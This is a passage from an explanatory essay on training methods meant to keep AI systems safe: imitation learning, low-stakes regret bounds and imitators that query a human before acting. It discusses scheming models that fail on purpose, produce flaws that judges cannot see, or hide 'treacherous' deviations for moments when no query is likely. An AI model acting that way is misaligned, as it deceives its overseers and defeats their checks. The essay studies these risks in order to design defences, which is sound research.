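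Greenblatt argued that a catastrophe in this setting requires the AI both to be scheming and to be able to recognise the unfamiliar state. He added that the bounds depend on assumptions about learning that nobody can prove for neural networks, though they seem reasonable in practice.

DAgger's theorem applies to intentional failures, but it treats them like any other disagreement with the demonstrator, so it can't produce a figure like one in 10 million. If the best policy available to the assistant disagrees with the engineers on 1% of one-word tasks, the theorem allows 10 million disagreements in a billion tasks, and all of them could be intentional. The much lower estimate depends on the further claim that training removes intentional failures far faster than honest errors.

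The length of the pieces is also harder to choose than in ordinary imitation learning. According to tjbai, longer pieces there require more resources but give a stronger guarantee that the learner matches the expert. Here they also make it easier for the AI to recognise its own text. Another commenter suggested using a second model to reword both human and machine text to remove the quirks that distinguish them.

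### Avoiding a failure without recognising it

The main attraction of imitation is that nobody has to recognise subtle failures. In Roger and Greenblatt's words, "we just need to avoid making them ourselves". Judges would approve the login page with a security flaw that no engineer can find, so training on their ratings would encourage more pages like it. If an engineer instead demonstrates the task by writing a login page without the flaw, training on that page makes the flawed version less probable, even though the engineer has never noticed the flaw.

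The engineers do have to avoid the flaw themselves, though. If one in 50 of their own login pages has it, a perfect imitator will reproduce it at the same rate. The method is also better at preventing hidden flaws than at repairing them. An engineer who continues partly written code that already contains one will probably build on it without noticing. From the continuation, the assistant can learn how to carry on without adding another flaw, but not how to fix the first. DAgger's guarantee depends on people being able to recover from mistakes, which they can't do if they don't see them.

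Imitation may not produce systems as capable as developers want, and Roger and Greenblatt accept that reinforcement learning may be necessary. They suggest that an imitator could still help as the reference model in RLHF, which usually includes a penalty for straying from such a model. The penalty would then discourage outputs that a person would be very unlikely to write, such as an elaborate attempt to fool the judges. But a scheming reference model might detect that a machine had written the text so far and give a high probability to a harmful continuation. The developer would therefore have to train the reference model on continuations too, perhaps in much shorter pieces, because text from a system trained by reinforcement learning may look non-human much sooner.

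### The low-stakes setting

Even if the estimate is right, about 100 intentional failures remain in a billion answers. Whether the company can accept that depends on how much harm one failure can do. *Low stakes alignment* (Christiano, 2021) describes a setting in which it can, because no small number of decisions matters much. People in this setting care only about the system's average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. This requires that AI systems be unable to corrupt their training or seize control of resources quickly.

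Christiano makes this precise by comparing the system with an aligned one, roughly one that acts as people want. Let Uₜ(y) be the expected value of the outcome if the system chooses y at step t and then makes every later decision as an aligned system would. The constant ρ is the largest possible difference in this value between two choices at the same step. It corresponds to the recoverability u in DAgger's bound, except that an aligned system takes over instead of the demonstrator. The constant k is the retraining delay, meaning the developer can train the system on everything up to step t before it makes decision t + k.

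Over T decisions, the target is to lose no more than

O(ρk√T)

compared with an aligned system. Take ρ = 1, k = 10 and T = 10,000, and let the constant hidden in the O be 1. The permitted loss is 1 × 10 × 100 = 1,000, or 0.1 per decision, whereas a system that always made the worst choice could lose up to 10,000. After a million decisions, the permitted loss is 10,000, or 0.01 per decision. The total keeps growing, but more slowly than the number of decisions. With a delay of 10, the bound is uninformative for the first 100 decisions, since it permits the largest loss possible.

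Continual retraining deals with distribution shift because the system doesn't have to get unfamiliar states right the first time. Suppose the company changes its payment provider, and the assistant starts making bad decisions about code it has never seen. About ten decisions pass before the first of them can affect its training. Their total loss is at most ρk, which is 10 here. The assistant then begins to adapt, even if nobody foresaw the change or prepared examples for it.

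The proof adds up the value lost at each decision. At step t, the system chooses yₜ, while the aligned choice is yₜ*. Uₜ(yₜ) is the value of choosing yₜ and making aligned choices from then on. The next of those aligned choices is yₜ₊₁*, so Uₜ(yₜ) = Uₜ₊₁(yₜ₊₁*). The total loss is therefore the sum of the differences Uₜ(yₜ*) − Uₜ(yₜ). If aligned decisions throughout would be worth 100, and the first three actual choices bring this down to 99.5, 99.5 and 98.9, the loss so far is 0.5 + 0 + 0.6 = 1.1. The system is trained to reduce these differences, so the remaining question is whether training can keep their sum below the target.

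### Convex losses and neural networks

It can if the loss is convex. The standard training method, gradient descent, repeatedly moves the system's parameters in the direction that reduces the latest loss fastest. The textbook *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) shows that its regret is at most (3/2)GD√T, where G is an upper limit on the steepness of the loss and D is the greatest distance between two allowed parameter settings.

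Convexity matters because a tangent to the graph of a convex function never rises above the graph. If the current parameters have a higher loss than the best ones, the tangent at the current parameters must fall by at least that difference between the two points. The slope therefore can't be zero while the loss is above its minimum. But a neural network's loss can have dips where the slope is zero even though much better parameters exist elsewhere. A system stuck in such a dip and losing 0.3 per decision would lose 3,000 over 10,000 decisions, three times the target, and more data from the same tasks might never get it out.

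In the convex case, Christiano's target is looser than necessary. The textbook *Online Learning* (2019) gives O(√(τT)) as the best possible regret when feedback arrives τ rounds late. With a delay of 10 and a constant of 1, the regret is about 316 instead of 1,000.

*Provable Regret Bounds for Deep Online Learning and Control* (Chen, Minasyan and colleagues, 2021) proves a bound of this type for neural networks, but only for extremely wide ones. In such a network, the parameters need to move so little during training that the loss is nearly convex. The required width grows at least as the 36th power of the number of arbitrary examples the network must be able to fit. Ten examples would require around 10³⁶ neurons per layer, ignoring constants. The proof therefore doesn't cover any network that a company could build, though a similar bound may well hold for smaller networks.

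Christiano still expects a similar bound to hold for real networks. He reasons that if gradient descent can't find the best parameters, aligned and unaligned systems both suffer, so the fair comparison is with the best system that training can find. He adds that any satisfactory alignment method already has to explain why an aligned system is not much harder to find than an unaligned one, and that this is most of what a regret bound requires. The bound therefore depends on a problem that the method still has to solve. Christiano says the experiments he knew of were broadly consistent with the theory and that he would change his mind if other experiments weren't.

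The argument also assumes that the developer can compute Uₜ exactly. Christiano acknowledges that nobody can, since the best decision may depend on facts that emerge years later. He chose the low-stakes setting largely to isolate this difficulty, because retraining handles unfamiliar states and leaves the problem of finding a good objective. In practice, the objective comes from demonstrators or judges, and retraining doesn't remove bias from their labels. If that bias makes the system lose 0.05 per decision, it loses 500 over 10,000 decisions and 50,000 over a million, when the permitted loss is only 10,000.

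### Harm in small pieces

Low stakes don't guarantee safety. Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change has to happen in tiny steps over thousands of days. If people can't understand what the AI is doing, things can still get worse "in a thousand tiny pieces".

Suppose each of the assistant's changes makes the shop's software slightly harder for people to understand, a loss of 0.2. Each decision is low-stakes, but if judges can't see the loss, they rate the changes as harmless, and retraining has nothing to correct. After 10,000 changes the total loss is 2,000, twice the permitted amount, even though the system has learned its objective perfectly. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, whose argument for safety relies on Christiano's setting, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) also say that other methods might be needed to catch errors that are harmless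 individually but harmful together.

Demonstrators have an advantage here at first, because engineers who write their own changes have no reason to make the software steadily harder to understand, and an assistant that matches them won't do so either. But once the assistant has produced thousands of changes that nobody understands, an engineer who has to continue the work may not know what to write.

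A different problem arises if the steps lead to a point of no return. Each change might weaken the shop's backups a little, until the thousandth leaves the company unable to restore anything. The definition of Uₜ assumes aligned decisions from the next step on, so by that measure the first 999 changes do almost no harm, because an aligned system would stop and repair the backups. Nearly all of the loss comes from the last change. A long series of harmless-looking steps can therefore contain one decision with very high stakes, and ρ has to be large enough to cover it.

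### One irreversible action

Now suppose the assistant can delete the table of customer records, which has no backup. Deleting it would cause a loss of 5,000, while no other mistake causes a loss of more than 1. Since ρ has to cover the worst decision, it rises from 1 to 5,000. For 10,000 decisions with the same delay, the permitted loss becomes 5 million, far more than the company would lose if the assistant deleted the table once and got every other decision wrong. The permitted average would fall to 1 per decision only after 2.5 billion decisions, and the assistant could delete the table long before then.

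The imitation scheme has a similar weakness, because its estimate depends on engineers labelling some of the tasks on which the assistant would fail. If only 100 of the billion tasks give it a chance to delete the table, engineers who label 1% of the tasks have a 37% chance of missing all 100. Roger and Greenblatt suggest training more on tasks known to be risky, which helps only if people can identify those tasks in advance. The company can also lower the stakes by keeping backups or requiring two people to approve a deletion, but it has to do this for every irreversible action the assistant can take.

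In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) argue that ordinary regret is the wrong goal when mistakes can be irreparable. A bound like Christiano's makes the average loss per decision go to zero, which still allows mistakes of any size if they are rare enough. Plaut and colleagues require the total probability of catastrophe to go to zero as the number of decisions grows. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) describes a version of this goal in which total irreversible damage must go to zero. A system can't meet either goal by trial and error, since it would learn that deleting the table was a disaster only after deleting it, so it has to get help from a person before it acts.

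## Asking the human only when unsure: a guarantee and its price

To ask for help before it acts, a system must recognise when it doesn't know what the person would do. DAgger avoids this problem because the demonstrator labels every state the system reaches and the next run starts over. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, designed an imitator for a world that never resets. One of their examples is a sales representative who emails potential clients. A company can't restart its relationship with a client it has offended, and no simulation could anticipate what every client will want.

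### Acting where the leading models agree

The imitator keeps a set of models, each of which is a complete policy that the demonstrator might be following. Every model π has a prior weight w(π), and the weights add up to 1. Whenever the demonstrator chooses an action, the imitator multiplies each model's weight by the probability that the model gave to that action, then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1 again. If sₖ is the state at step k and aₖ is the action taken there, the weight after t steps is

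w(π | sₜ) ∝ w(π) × the product of π(aₖ | sₖ) over all steps k at which the demonstrator chose.

The imitator's own actions don't affect the weights, because they carry no evidence about the demonstrator. At each step it does the following:

1. It ranks the models by current weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those above it. These are the leading models. The developer chooses α, a small number, and there can be at most 1/α leading models.
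2. It gives each action the lowest probability that any leading model gives it.
3. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1. With the probability left over, the imitator queries the demonstrator, who then chooses the action.

The query probability is therefore

θ(s) = 1 − Σₐ min π(a | s),

where the minimum is over the leading models and the sum is over all the actions.

Suppose the coding assistant has two models of the engineer who fixes the double payments. Each starts with weight 0.5, and α is 0.1.

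| | Disable the button | Change the server | Delete the customer table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Model B | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| Assistant acting alone | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0 |

The last row adds up to 0.70, so the assistant asks the engineer with probability 0.30. It never deletes the table on its own, because model A gives that action zero probability. If A is the true model, the assistant and the engineer together change the server with probability 0.30 + 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.39, which is 1.3 times the engineer's own probability. This is the largest possible increase, because while the true model is among the leading ones, no action becomes more than 1 + θ times as probable as when the demonstrator acts alone.

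Suppose the same problem keeps coming up. If the engineer disables the button in seven of the first ten queries and changes the server in three, the odds are about 8 to 1 in favour of model A. Model B has a weight of 11%, so it remains a leading model. After twenty queries in the same proportions, B's weight is 1.5% and it is no longer a leading model. The assistant then stops asking, and disables the button with probability 0.7 or changes the server with probability 0.3. It stops even though the engineer's choices are still unpredictable, because it asks only when its leading models disagree about the probabilities.

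### The theorems

Let w be the prior weight of the true model. The first theorem to consider concerns the risk that the imitator wrongly drops this model, as it could if the engineer happened to make an unusual run of choices. Cohen and colleagues proved that the true model stays among the leading ones forever with probability at least

1 − α/w.

In the example this is only 1 − 0.1/0.5 = 80%, but with α = 0.001 it is 99.8%. The guarantee holds because 1 divided by the true model's current weight never rises on average. This quantity starts at 1/w and would have to exceed 1/α before the model could drop out. A positive quantity that doesn't rise on average has at most an α/w chance of ever climbing from 1/w to 1/α.

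The theorem on limited querying covers the imitator's whole lifetime. If |A| is the number of available actions and θₜ is the query probability at step t, then the expected value of

θ₀³ + θ₁³ + θ₂³ + …

is at most s = |A| α⁻³ (24/w + 12).

The theorem bounds the sum of the cubed query probabilities, which doesn't limit the total number of queries. If the query probability at step t were 1/√t, for example, the cubes would sum to about 2.6 over all time, while the expected number of queries would reach about 2,000 after a million steps and keep growing. The theorem also implies that the expected number of queries in the first t steps is at most s^(1/3) × t^(2/3), so queries become an ever smaller share of the steps. The probabilities are cubed because the proof limits the squared disagreement between models on the demonstrator's choices, and the imitator sees such a choice only with the query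 probability θ.

The main theorem is about keeping unlikely events unlikely. Let B be any event in the first t steps, such as the loss of the customer table, and let p be its probability if the demonstrator had acted throughout. The probability that B happens while the true model remains among the leading ones is at most

t²s / [log(t²s / 27p) − 3 log log(1 + t^(2/3) s^(1/3) / 3p^(1/3))]³.

This bound goes to zero as p does. If the engineer would never let the table be lost, p is 0, and the imitator can lose the table only after dropping the true model, which happens with probability at most α/w.

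For events that the demonstrator might cause, however rarely, the bound is extremely weak, because it shrinks only with the cube of the logarithm of 1/p. With two actions, w = 0.5, α = 0.01 and 1,000 steps, p would have to be below about 10^(−99,000) to get the bound down to 1%. The bound is weak partly because the limit on querying holds only on average. A rare event might occur in exactly the runs where the imitator queries far more than usual and the factors of 1 + θ multiply.

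Cohen and colleagues still see an advantage over earlier theorems, which assume a limit on how bad any outcome can be. People accept a one-in-ten chance of many events but keep devastating ones much rarer, so a rise in risk from one in a billion to 1% should worry them far more than a rise from 1% to 2%.

Greater safety in this scheme requires more queries. If the company wants at most a one-in-a-million chance of dropping the true model, it must set α to w/10⁶, where w is the true model's prior weight. Then s grows in proportion to 1/w⁴, so if w is ten times smaller, the bound on querying is 10,000 times larger. Cohen and colleagues don't know whether a better rate is possible.

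### A travel agent with three fussy clients

Cohen and colleagues illustrated the imitator with an invented travel agent who arranges restaurants for three clients. For each request, the agent answers four yes-or-no questions, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star. Clients like variety, so the agent says yes to each question with a probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1, depending on the client. Three clients and four questions give twelve probabilities, each with three possible values, so there are 3¹², or 531,441, possible models of the agent. A client quits after seeing strong evidence that someone is using the wrong probabilities.

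The researchers set α to 10⁻¹⁴ and ran the simulation 20 times, with 32,768 steps each time. No client quit in any run. The imitator made about 487 queries per run, or 1.5% of the steps, but in five steps out of eight nobody wanted a restaurant and every model agreed on doing nothing. The imitator therefore referred about 4% of the roughly 12,300 real requests in each run to the human.

After 1,000 steps of one run, the leading models assigned probabilities from 0.11 to 0.44 to a particular set of answers for the second client, and the imitator cautiously used the lowest, 0.11.

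The proved bound is far looser than these results. There are 17 possible actions, and if all the models start with equal weight, s is about 2 × 10⁵⁰. Even if the imitator asks at every one of the 32,768 steps, the cubed query probabilities can't add up to more than 32,768, so the theorem puts no limit on querying in this simulation. The good performance on queries is therefore an experimental result, from a problem in which the true policy was certain to be among the models. The other guarantee is useful here, since it puts the chance of ever dropping the true model at no more than about one in 190 million.

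### Realizability and fairness

The theorems assume realizability, meaning that the demonstrator's true policy is one of the imitator's models and has a positive prior weight. The set of models can be infinite if they can be listed one by one. For example, it could contain every computer program that produces a policy, with less weight for longer programs. The assumption would then hold if a program could reproduce the engineer's choices exactly, but w might be tiny. A developer also needs a rough estimate of w to choose α, and Cohen and colleagues have no general method for estimating it. They accept that in many settings any computational model of a person will be somewhat wrong.

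A very capable AI might have an advantage here. Cohen pointed out in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (2021), his post presenting the work, that the imitator can be bigger than the demonstrator it models.

Li (2025), in *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, showed how much this assumption can save. In Li's setting, the learner can ask for any action's score under an expert's value function. The learner's aim is to do nearly as well as the expert, falling short by at most ε. If the expert's policy is among the learner's candidates, an existing algorithm called AggreVaTe needs on the order of

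(H²/ε²) × log(|Π|/δ)

runs of the task, where H is the number of steps, |Π| is the number of candidate policies and δ is the permitted chance of failure. With a million candidates, log |Π| is only about 14. A version of the algorithm also works if the expert names an action instead of giving values.

If the expert's policy isn't among the candidates, the number of queries or trials can grow in proportion to |Π| itself, which is a million here. This can happen even if one candidate performs as well as the expert. In Li's example, that candidate succeeds through one particular sequence of choices. The expert gives every early choice the same value, because it can succeed later in a complicated way that no candidate can copy. The expert's correct answers therefore don't help the learner find the one sequence that would work for it. Li considers realizability an unreasonable assumption when the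 candidates are neural networks and the experts are human annotators.

The theorem about unlikely events also requires fairness. The world is fair if what follows an action doesn't depend on whether the imitator or the demonstrator chose it. It would be unfair if the shop's customers reacted differently to an email because they knew an AI had written it. The demonstrator must be fair too, so an engineer's choices can't depend on how often the assistant has asked before. An engineer who grows careless after hundreds of queries breaks this condition. Without fairness, an imitator could copy every action perfectly and still bring about different events. The researcher Vanessa Kosoy pointed out in a comment on Cohen's post that a person's action and the same action by an AI are not physically identical, and that an attacker might exploit the difference.

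### How many queries does safety need?

Cohen's post was about the inner alignment problem, the risk that training selects a model with goals of its own. One of the imitator's models of the engineer might predict the engineer perfectly until a false prediction would serve its own goals. The imitator is meant to catch such a treacherous model by asking the engineer when that model's predictions differ from the others'.

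Christiano replied with a case in which this would take about 1/w queries. Suppose there are 1,000 equally weighted models of a person who always does the same thing in the same state. The imitator faces 1,000 decisions, any of which could be catastrophic. On 999 of them, one wrong model's prediction differs from all the others, a different model each time. On the remaining decision, the 999 wrong models all predict the same catastrophic action, and only the true model predicts something else. Since the imitator can't tell which decision this is, it has to query on all of them.

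Cohen replied that the decisions aren't quite symmetrical, because the queries rule out some wrong models along the way. But he agreed with the conclusion and added that his own bound was worse than 1/w. For a model of a person, 1/w could be enormous. Christiano discussed models a trillion bits long. If each extra bit halves the prior weight, w for such a model is about 2^(−10¹²), so 1/w is about 2^(10¹²).

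Kosoy answered by sketching a different rule for two possible actions and deterministic models. δ is now a known lower limit on the true model's prior weight, and ε is an upper limit on the combined prior weight of all the treacherous models. The imitator starts by discarding every model whose prior weight is below δ. At each step, it adds up the prior weights of the surviving models that predict each action. It takes the action with more weight if the lead exceeds ε or if no surviving model predicts the other action. Otherwise, it asks the human and eliminates the models that were wrong. A lead of more than ε is safe because the treacherous models don't have enough combined weight to produce it.

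While the surviving weight is much larger than ε, the two sides are nearly equal whenever the imitator queries, so each query removes about half of the weight. After about log(1/ε) queries, the surviving weight is close to ε. Every further query removes at least one model with a weight of at least δ, so there can be only about ε/δ more of them. The total is

O(log(1/ε) + ε/δ).

With ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.00001, this is roughly 10 + 100 queries, ignoring constants, compared with 100,000 for 1/δ. The reduction depends on treacherous models being rare. In Christiano's example they had 99.9% of the weight, so ε/δ is 999 and 1/δ is 1,000, and the new rule barely reduces the number of queries. Kosoy also assumed that asking the person instead of acting never makes matters worse, and that a predictor using only the harmless models would be safe. She thought the second assumption was plausible but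 needed a formal justification.

Christiano agreed that this settled how many queries are needed for Bayesian predictors and people whose choices aren't random. When people's choices are random, a treacherous model could shift the probabilities slightly, and he expected the number of queries to rise to about ε²/δ². In the numerical example, that would raise the number from 100 to 10,000.

He still saw three open problems. The first was whether ε/δ is small enough, and he thought there was a significant probability that it is 2¹⁰⁰ or more. The second was the amount of computation required. Efficient learning algorithms probably run one model most of the time, as a neural network does, while this rule has to compare many models and might multiply the computation for each decision by ε/δ. The third was whether it is safe for an AI to stop and wait for an answer, since many AI systems might stop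 at the same time.

Cohen was more optimistic about the ratio. He expected most wrong models to fail almost immediately, since at least half of them would mispredict something as specific as a paragraph of text. The true model's weight would then roughly double with each observation. Cohen and colleagues also suggest starting with a period in which the demonstrator makes every choice. In the travel agent example, about 19 doublings would raise the true model's weight from one in 531,441 to nearly 1. Christiano accepted that this would work for a while, but he thought competent treacherous models would survive because they would make almost no mistakes before the treacherous one.

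They also disagreed about whether the treacherous models or the honest one would be simpler. Cohen argued that a treacherous model has to work out what the person would do and then decide when to deviate, so the honest part alone should be shorter. Christiano answered that part of a program isn't always shorter than the whole. A short program can generate a longer one and then run it, and a treacherous model might find a more compact way of arriving at the person's behaviour. He would not be surprised if the honest model took 100 extra bits out of a trillion. Each extra bit doubles the ratio, so those 100 bits alone would make it 2¹⁰⁰.

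Even a large ratio might be manageable if the treacherous models all deviated at the same time, because a single query would expose them. Cohen thought that many would choose the same few important moments, since none of them gains by spreading out to exhaust the developer's queries. Christiano replied that a competent model would avoid any moment when a query was nearly certain. If there were a billion such models and the developer could make a billion queries, he argued, the developer should expect at least as much harm as the billionth-best opportunity for treachery would cause. Cohen answered that if α is low enough, every deviation raises the chance of a query, whenever it happens. He also cared about the share of steps that need a query rather than the total number of queries. They ended the exchange without agreeing on how large the ratio would be.

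The researcher Evan Hubinger first objected that, by making the learner perfectly Bayesian, Cohen had assumed the problem didn't arise. He withdrew the objection after Rohin Shah explained that the Bayesian updating stood for the training process, which might still select a treacherous model. Hubinger still thought most of the danger came from the ways gradient descent differs from Bayesian updating. The theorems don't cover those differences.

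### Asking for help in unfamiliar states

Plaut and colleagues avoided Bayesian models because they are hard to compute with in complex environments. Their learner asks when the current state is too far from those in which it already knows the right action. For this to work, similar states must call for similar actions, an assumption they call local generalization. Let μ(s, a) be the probability of avoiding catastrophe when taking action a in state s, and let m(s) be the action that the demonstrator, whom they call the mentor, would take there. The assumption is that for any two states s and s′,

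|μ(s, m(s)) − μ(s, m(s′))| ≤ L × (distance between s and s′),

where L is a constant. In their example, an X-ray with a 3.1 mm spot probably carries about the same cancer risk as one with a 3 mm spot, so advice about one applies to the other. For the coding assistant, the measure of distance would have to place the command that deletes a temporary table far from the one that deletes the customer table, though the two differ by only a few letters.

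Local generalization alone isn't enough. Plaut and colleagues proved that if the learner queries the mentor on a vanishing share of steps, its worst-case chance of avoiding catastrophe approaches zero, even if the mentor is always safe. Their proof divides the possible states into many small sections, each with its own safe action, so an answer in one section doesn't help in another. The learner gets no answer in most sections and has to guess. Each wrong guess is only slightly risky, but the risks accumulate. If half of a million steps each carry a one-in-10,000 risk, the chance of surviving them all is about e⁻⁵⁰.

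The learner can succeed if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that isn't too flexible. One measure of flexibility is the VC dimension. For two possible actions, it is the largest number of states for which the class has a policy matching every possible combination of actions. If this number is finite and the states aren't too concentrated in a few places, the method in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* works as follows:

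1. An ordinary learning algorithm proposes an action for the current state.
2. The learner finds the nearest earlier state in which it asked for help because the state was unfamiliar and the mentor took that same action.
3. If this state is further away than a set threshold, the learner asks the mentor and does what the mentor says.
4. Otherwise it takes the proposed action. It also queries at random now and then, so that the algorithm in step 1 keeps improving.

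The ordinary algorithm keeps the number of mistakes low, and the threshold limits how much risk each mistake can add. If the learner makes 20 mistakes and none adds more than 0.001 to the risk, the total added risk is at most 0.02. The proof also relies on realizability, the assumption that the class contains the mentor's policy. Under that assumption, if the ordinary algorithm gets an answer at every step, its number of mistakes grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. Without realizability, the usual bounds grow with the square root of the number of steps, which is too fast for the rest of the proof.

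For T steps and states described by n numbers, the total irreversible damage beyond the mentor's shrinks roughly as T^(−1/(2n+2)), and the number of queries grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). The algorithm also earns nearly as much average reward as the mentor would have earned from the same starting point. This is a demanding comparison, because a learner that ruins everything on its first step is still measured against the mentor's reward from the original starting point, rather than against the best reward still possible.

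These rates are reasonable only for very simple states. Ignoring constants, the learner would make about 32,000 queries in a million steps with n = 1, about 530,000 with n = 10, and about 930,000, or 93% of the time, with n = 100. Reducing the damage term to 0.1 with n = 10 would take 10²² steps. The number of queries rises so quickly because the mentor's answers have to cover the whole space of states. An initial set of demonstrations might reduce it considerably. The method also assumes that the learner can measure the distance between states perfectly. This amounts to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has.

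The learner's target is the mentor's performance. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* cites a 2019 result by Kosoy in which the learner can approach the best possible reward even if the mentor does not achieve it, provided that the mentor takes only safe actions and has some chance of taking the best one. That result requires finitely many states and hypotheses about the world, so a learner with enough time could eventually ask about every state.

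Asking only in unfamiliar states can greatly reduce labelling. Firouzkouhi, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Expert Query Control in Active Imitation Learning via Conformal Prediction*, tested such a rule on simulated robots. They trained a policy by behavioural cloning, ran it, and measured how far each state it reached was from the states the expert had already labelled. They then set a threshold so that only a chosen share of those states, such as 5%, lay beyond it. During further training, the learner requested labels only for states beyond the threshold. The learner matched or exceeded the expert's reward with up to 96% fewer queries than DAgger.

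The chosen share is not a reliable limit on the query rate, because the policy changes during training and later states don't resemble the ones used to set the threshold. Firouzkouhi and colleagues treat the limit as an idealisation. Their learner also finishes each run before it asks for any labels, which is convenient for the expert but can't prevent an irreversible mistake during the run. To prevent one, a learner needs the expert's answer before it acts, in a state unlike those the expert has already labelled and possibly unlike any the expert has ever seen.

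## What must be true of the people who are asked

In the proofs, the demonstrator is a function that returns an action for any state whenever the algorithm requests one. A real engineer is not always available, may not understand what the assistant has built, and might answer differently tomorrow. The guarantees apply to real engineers only if their answers are the kind of sample the proofs assume. Meeting that condition takes seven assumptions, though few guarantees need all of them.

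### Reaching someone in time

Someone must be able to answer for any state the system reaches, soon enough for the answer to be useful. How soon depends on the method. DAgger needs a label for every state it collects, while Roger and Greenblatt's scheme needs labels for only a sample of the tasks, but neither needs them immediately. Cohen and colleagues' imitator needs each answer before it acts.

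Suppose the company's copies of the assistant together take 100 actions a second and query an engineer on 1% of them, which makes one query a second. If an engineer takes five minutes to read the state and answer, 300 engineers must be working at any moment.

Robot developers already face this problem. *Force-Aware Residual DAgger via Trajectory Editing for Precision Insertion with Impedance Control* (2026) points out that if a person has to take control whenever the robot struggles, someone must watch all the time, which in effect limits each expert to one robot. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) describes ThriftyDAgger, in which the robot requests help when several versions of its policy disagree or when it estimates a low chance of finishing the task. This works only as well as those two estimates. With *VR-DAgger* (2026), people review two-second clips from the moments when the policy was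 least certain, instead of whole runs, which cut the time per example from 20.5 to 12.5 seconds on a task with a pan. Engineers can't understand 300 steps of programming as quickly as they may understand a two-second clip of a robot arm.

### Acting and labelling

Each label should be an action drawn from the policy the person would follow if they were in control, rather than a guess they make while watching. DAgger's bound compares the learner with the demonstrator. If engineers recommend actions they wouldn't take themselves, the bound still holds, but it compares the learner with an imaginary demonstrator who always takes the recommended actions, and nobody knows how well that demonstrator would perform.

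Laskey, Chuck and colleagues (2016) tested how much this matters in *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations*. They call behavioural cloning's way of collecting data human-centred sampling and DAgger's way robot-centred sampling. Ten students taught a robot arm to push one object clear of a cluster, each starting with 20 demonstrations on a game controller. For human-centred training, they gave 40 more demonstrations. For robot-centred training, they watched 40 of the robot's attempts at half speed and used a mouse to mark the movement it should have made. The robots succeeded about 60% of the time after human-centred training and 40% after robot-centred training.

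The robot's attempts also led to messier states, which could explain the gap even if the labels were sound. Laskey and colleagues therefore had five of the students perform the task and then try to enter the same movements on the labelling screen. The correlation between the movements they made and those they recommended was 0.60 for rotating the arm and only 0.22 for extending it, where 1 is a perfect match. Labelling is harder partly because the students had to predict the effect of a movement without seeing it.

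This was a small pilot study, and labelling can work. Ross and colleagues trained a kart to stay on the track using a human player's labels. In software, the company can also get around the problem by copying the state and having an engineer take over the copy, try a change, run the tests and submit the action that worked. This isn't possible when the state includes a person's reaction, such as that of a client who has just received an offensive email, because it can't be copied.

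Methods that hand over control meet this condition automatically, because the person performs the action. But they need someone to be available when the handover happens. *Compliant Residual DAgger* (2025) adds that a sudden takeover may leave a break in the training data, and proposes recording small corrections a person makes while the robot's policy keeps running.

### Random errors

Mistakes in the labels do much less harm if they are random. In one of Laskey and colleagues' simulations, a robot crossed a grid while avoiding penalty squares, and each label had a 30% chance of being a random action. Both kinds of sampling still reached the demonstrator's level, though they needed more data. A labeller who always recommended too large a movement would bias the labels.

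Noise can also make queries more valuable. Foster and colleagues found no general benefit from queries, but their learner only had to match the demonstrator, mistakes included. *Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression* (Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues, 2023) sets a harder goal, which is to match what the demonstrator would do without the noise, defined as the most probable action in each state. The paper proves that a learner with only a fixed record may need exponentially more demonstrations as the task gets longer, and that queries avoid this exponential growth.

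Suppose a single mistake ruins a 50-step task, and an engineer picks the right action nine times in ten. Only about 0.5% of the engineer's complete runs will contain no mistake, so the record will hardly ever show the final steps of a good run. If the learner could instead ask the engineer about each decision 11 times and follow the majority answer, it would complete about 98.5% of its runs correctly.

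The number of queries depends on the margin, which is the gap between the probabilities of the person's favourite action and the runner-up. Sekhari and colleagues' bound on this number grows as 1 divided by the square of the smallest margin. If an engineer chooses the right repair 90% of the time and another repair 10% of the time, the margin is 0.8. At 55% and 45%, the margin is 0.1 and the bound is 64 times larger. If the favourite action is wrong, more queries only make the learner more confident in it.

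### Stability across days, people and wording

The person's policy must also stay the same throughout: their answers may vary, but the probability of each answer in a given situation must not change. Cohen and colleagues' imitator relies on this heavily, because it combines the evidence from every query into one weight per model. If an engineer changes habits after a year, none of the imitator's fixed models is the true one. With DAgger, the same change means that no single policy fits the labels from all the rounds, so the error term ε_N rises.

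People do not always make the same choice when they repeat a judgement. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared the same pairs of AI answers twice, three days apart, and preferred the same answer both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. If people have settled preferences and each judgement independently has the same chance of departing from them, that chance is 20%, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. But these people could still have a stable policy that is random, choosing each answer with the same probability both times.

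In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two texts were, and gave much the same ratings when they saw the pair again in reverse order. But they often disagreed with one another. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, their agreement was 0.61 for similarity of form and 0.33 for similarity of meaning. If a developer pools answers from people who disagree, the assistant may learn a policy that none of them follows. For example, if half the engineers fix the double payment in the browser and half fix it on the server, the assistant might learn to start one fix and finish the other.

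Wording and time can change the probabilities themselves. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) cites an experiment in which rewording the instructions lowered agreement between annotators from 0.81 to 0.72, even though the annotators confirmed the task was the same. Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, had one expert divide three Sumerian myths into segments and label each segment's role in the story. Months later, the expert divided the texts in nearly the same places but changed the labels. The roles came in much the same order, but each began one step earlier or later. The study covers only one reader and three texts, but the change looks like a shift in policy rather than random error.

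### Choice blindness

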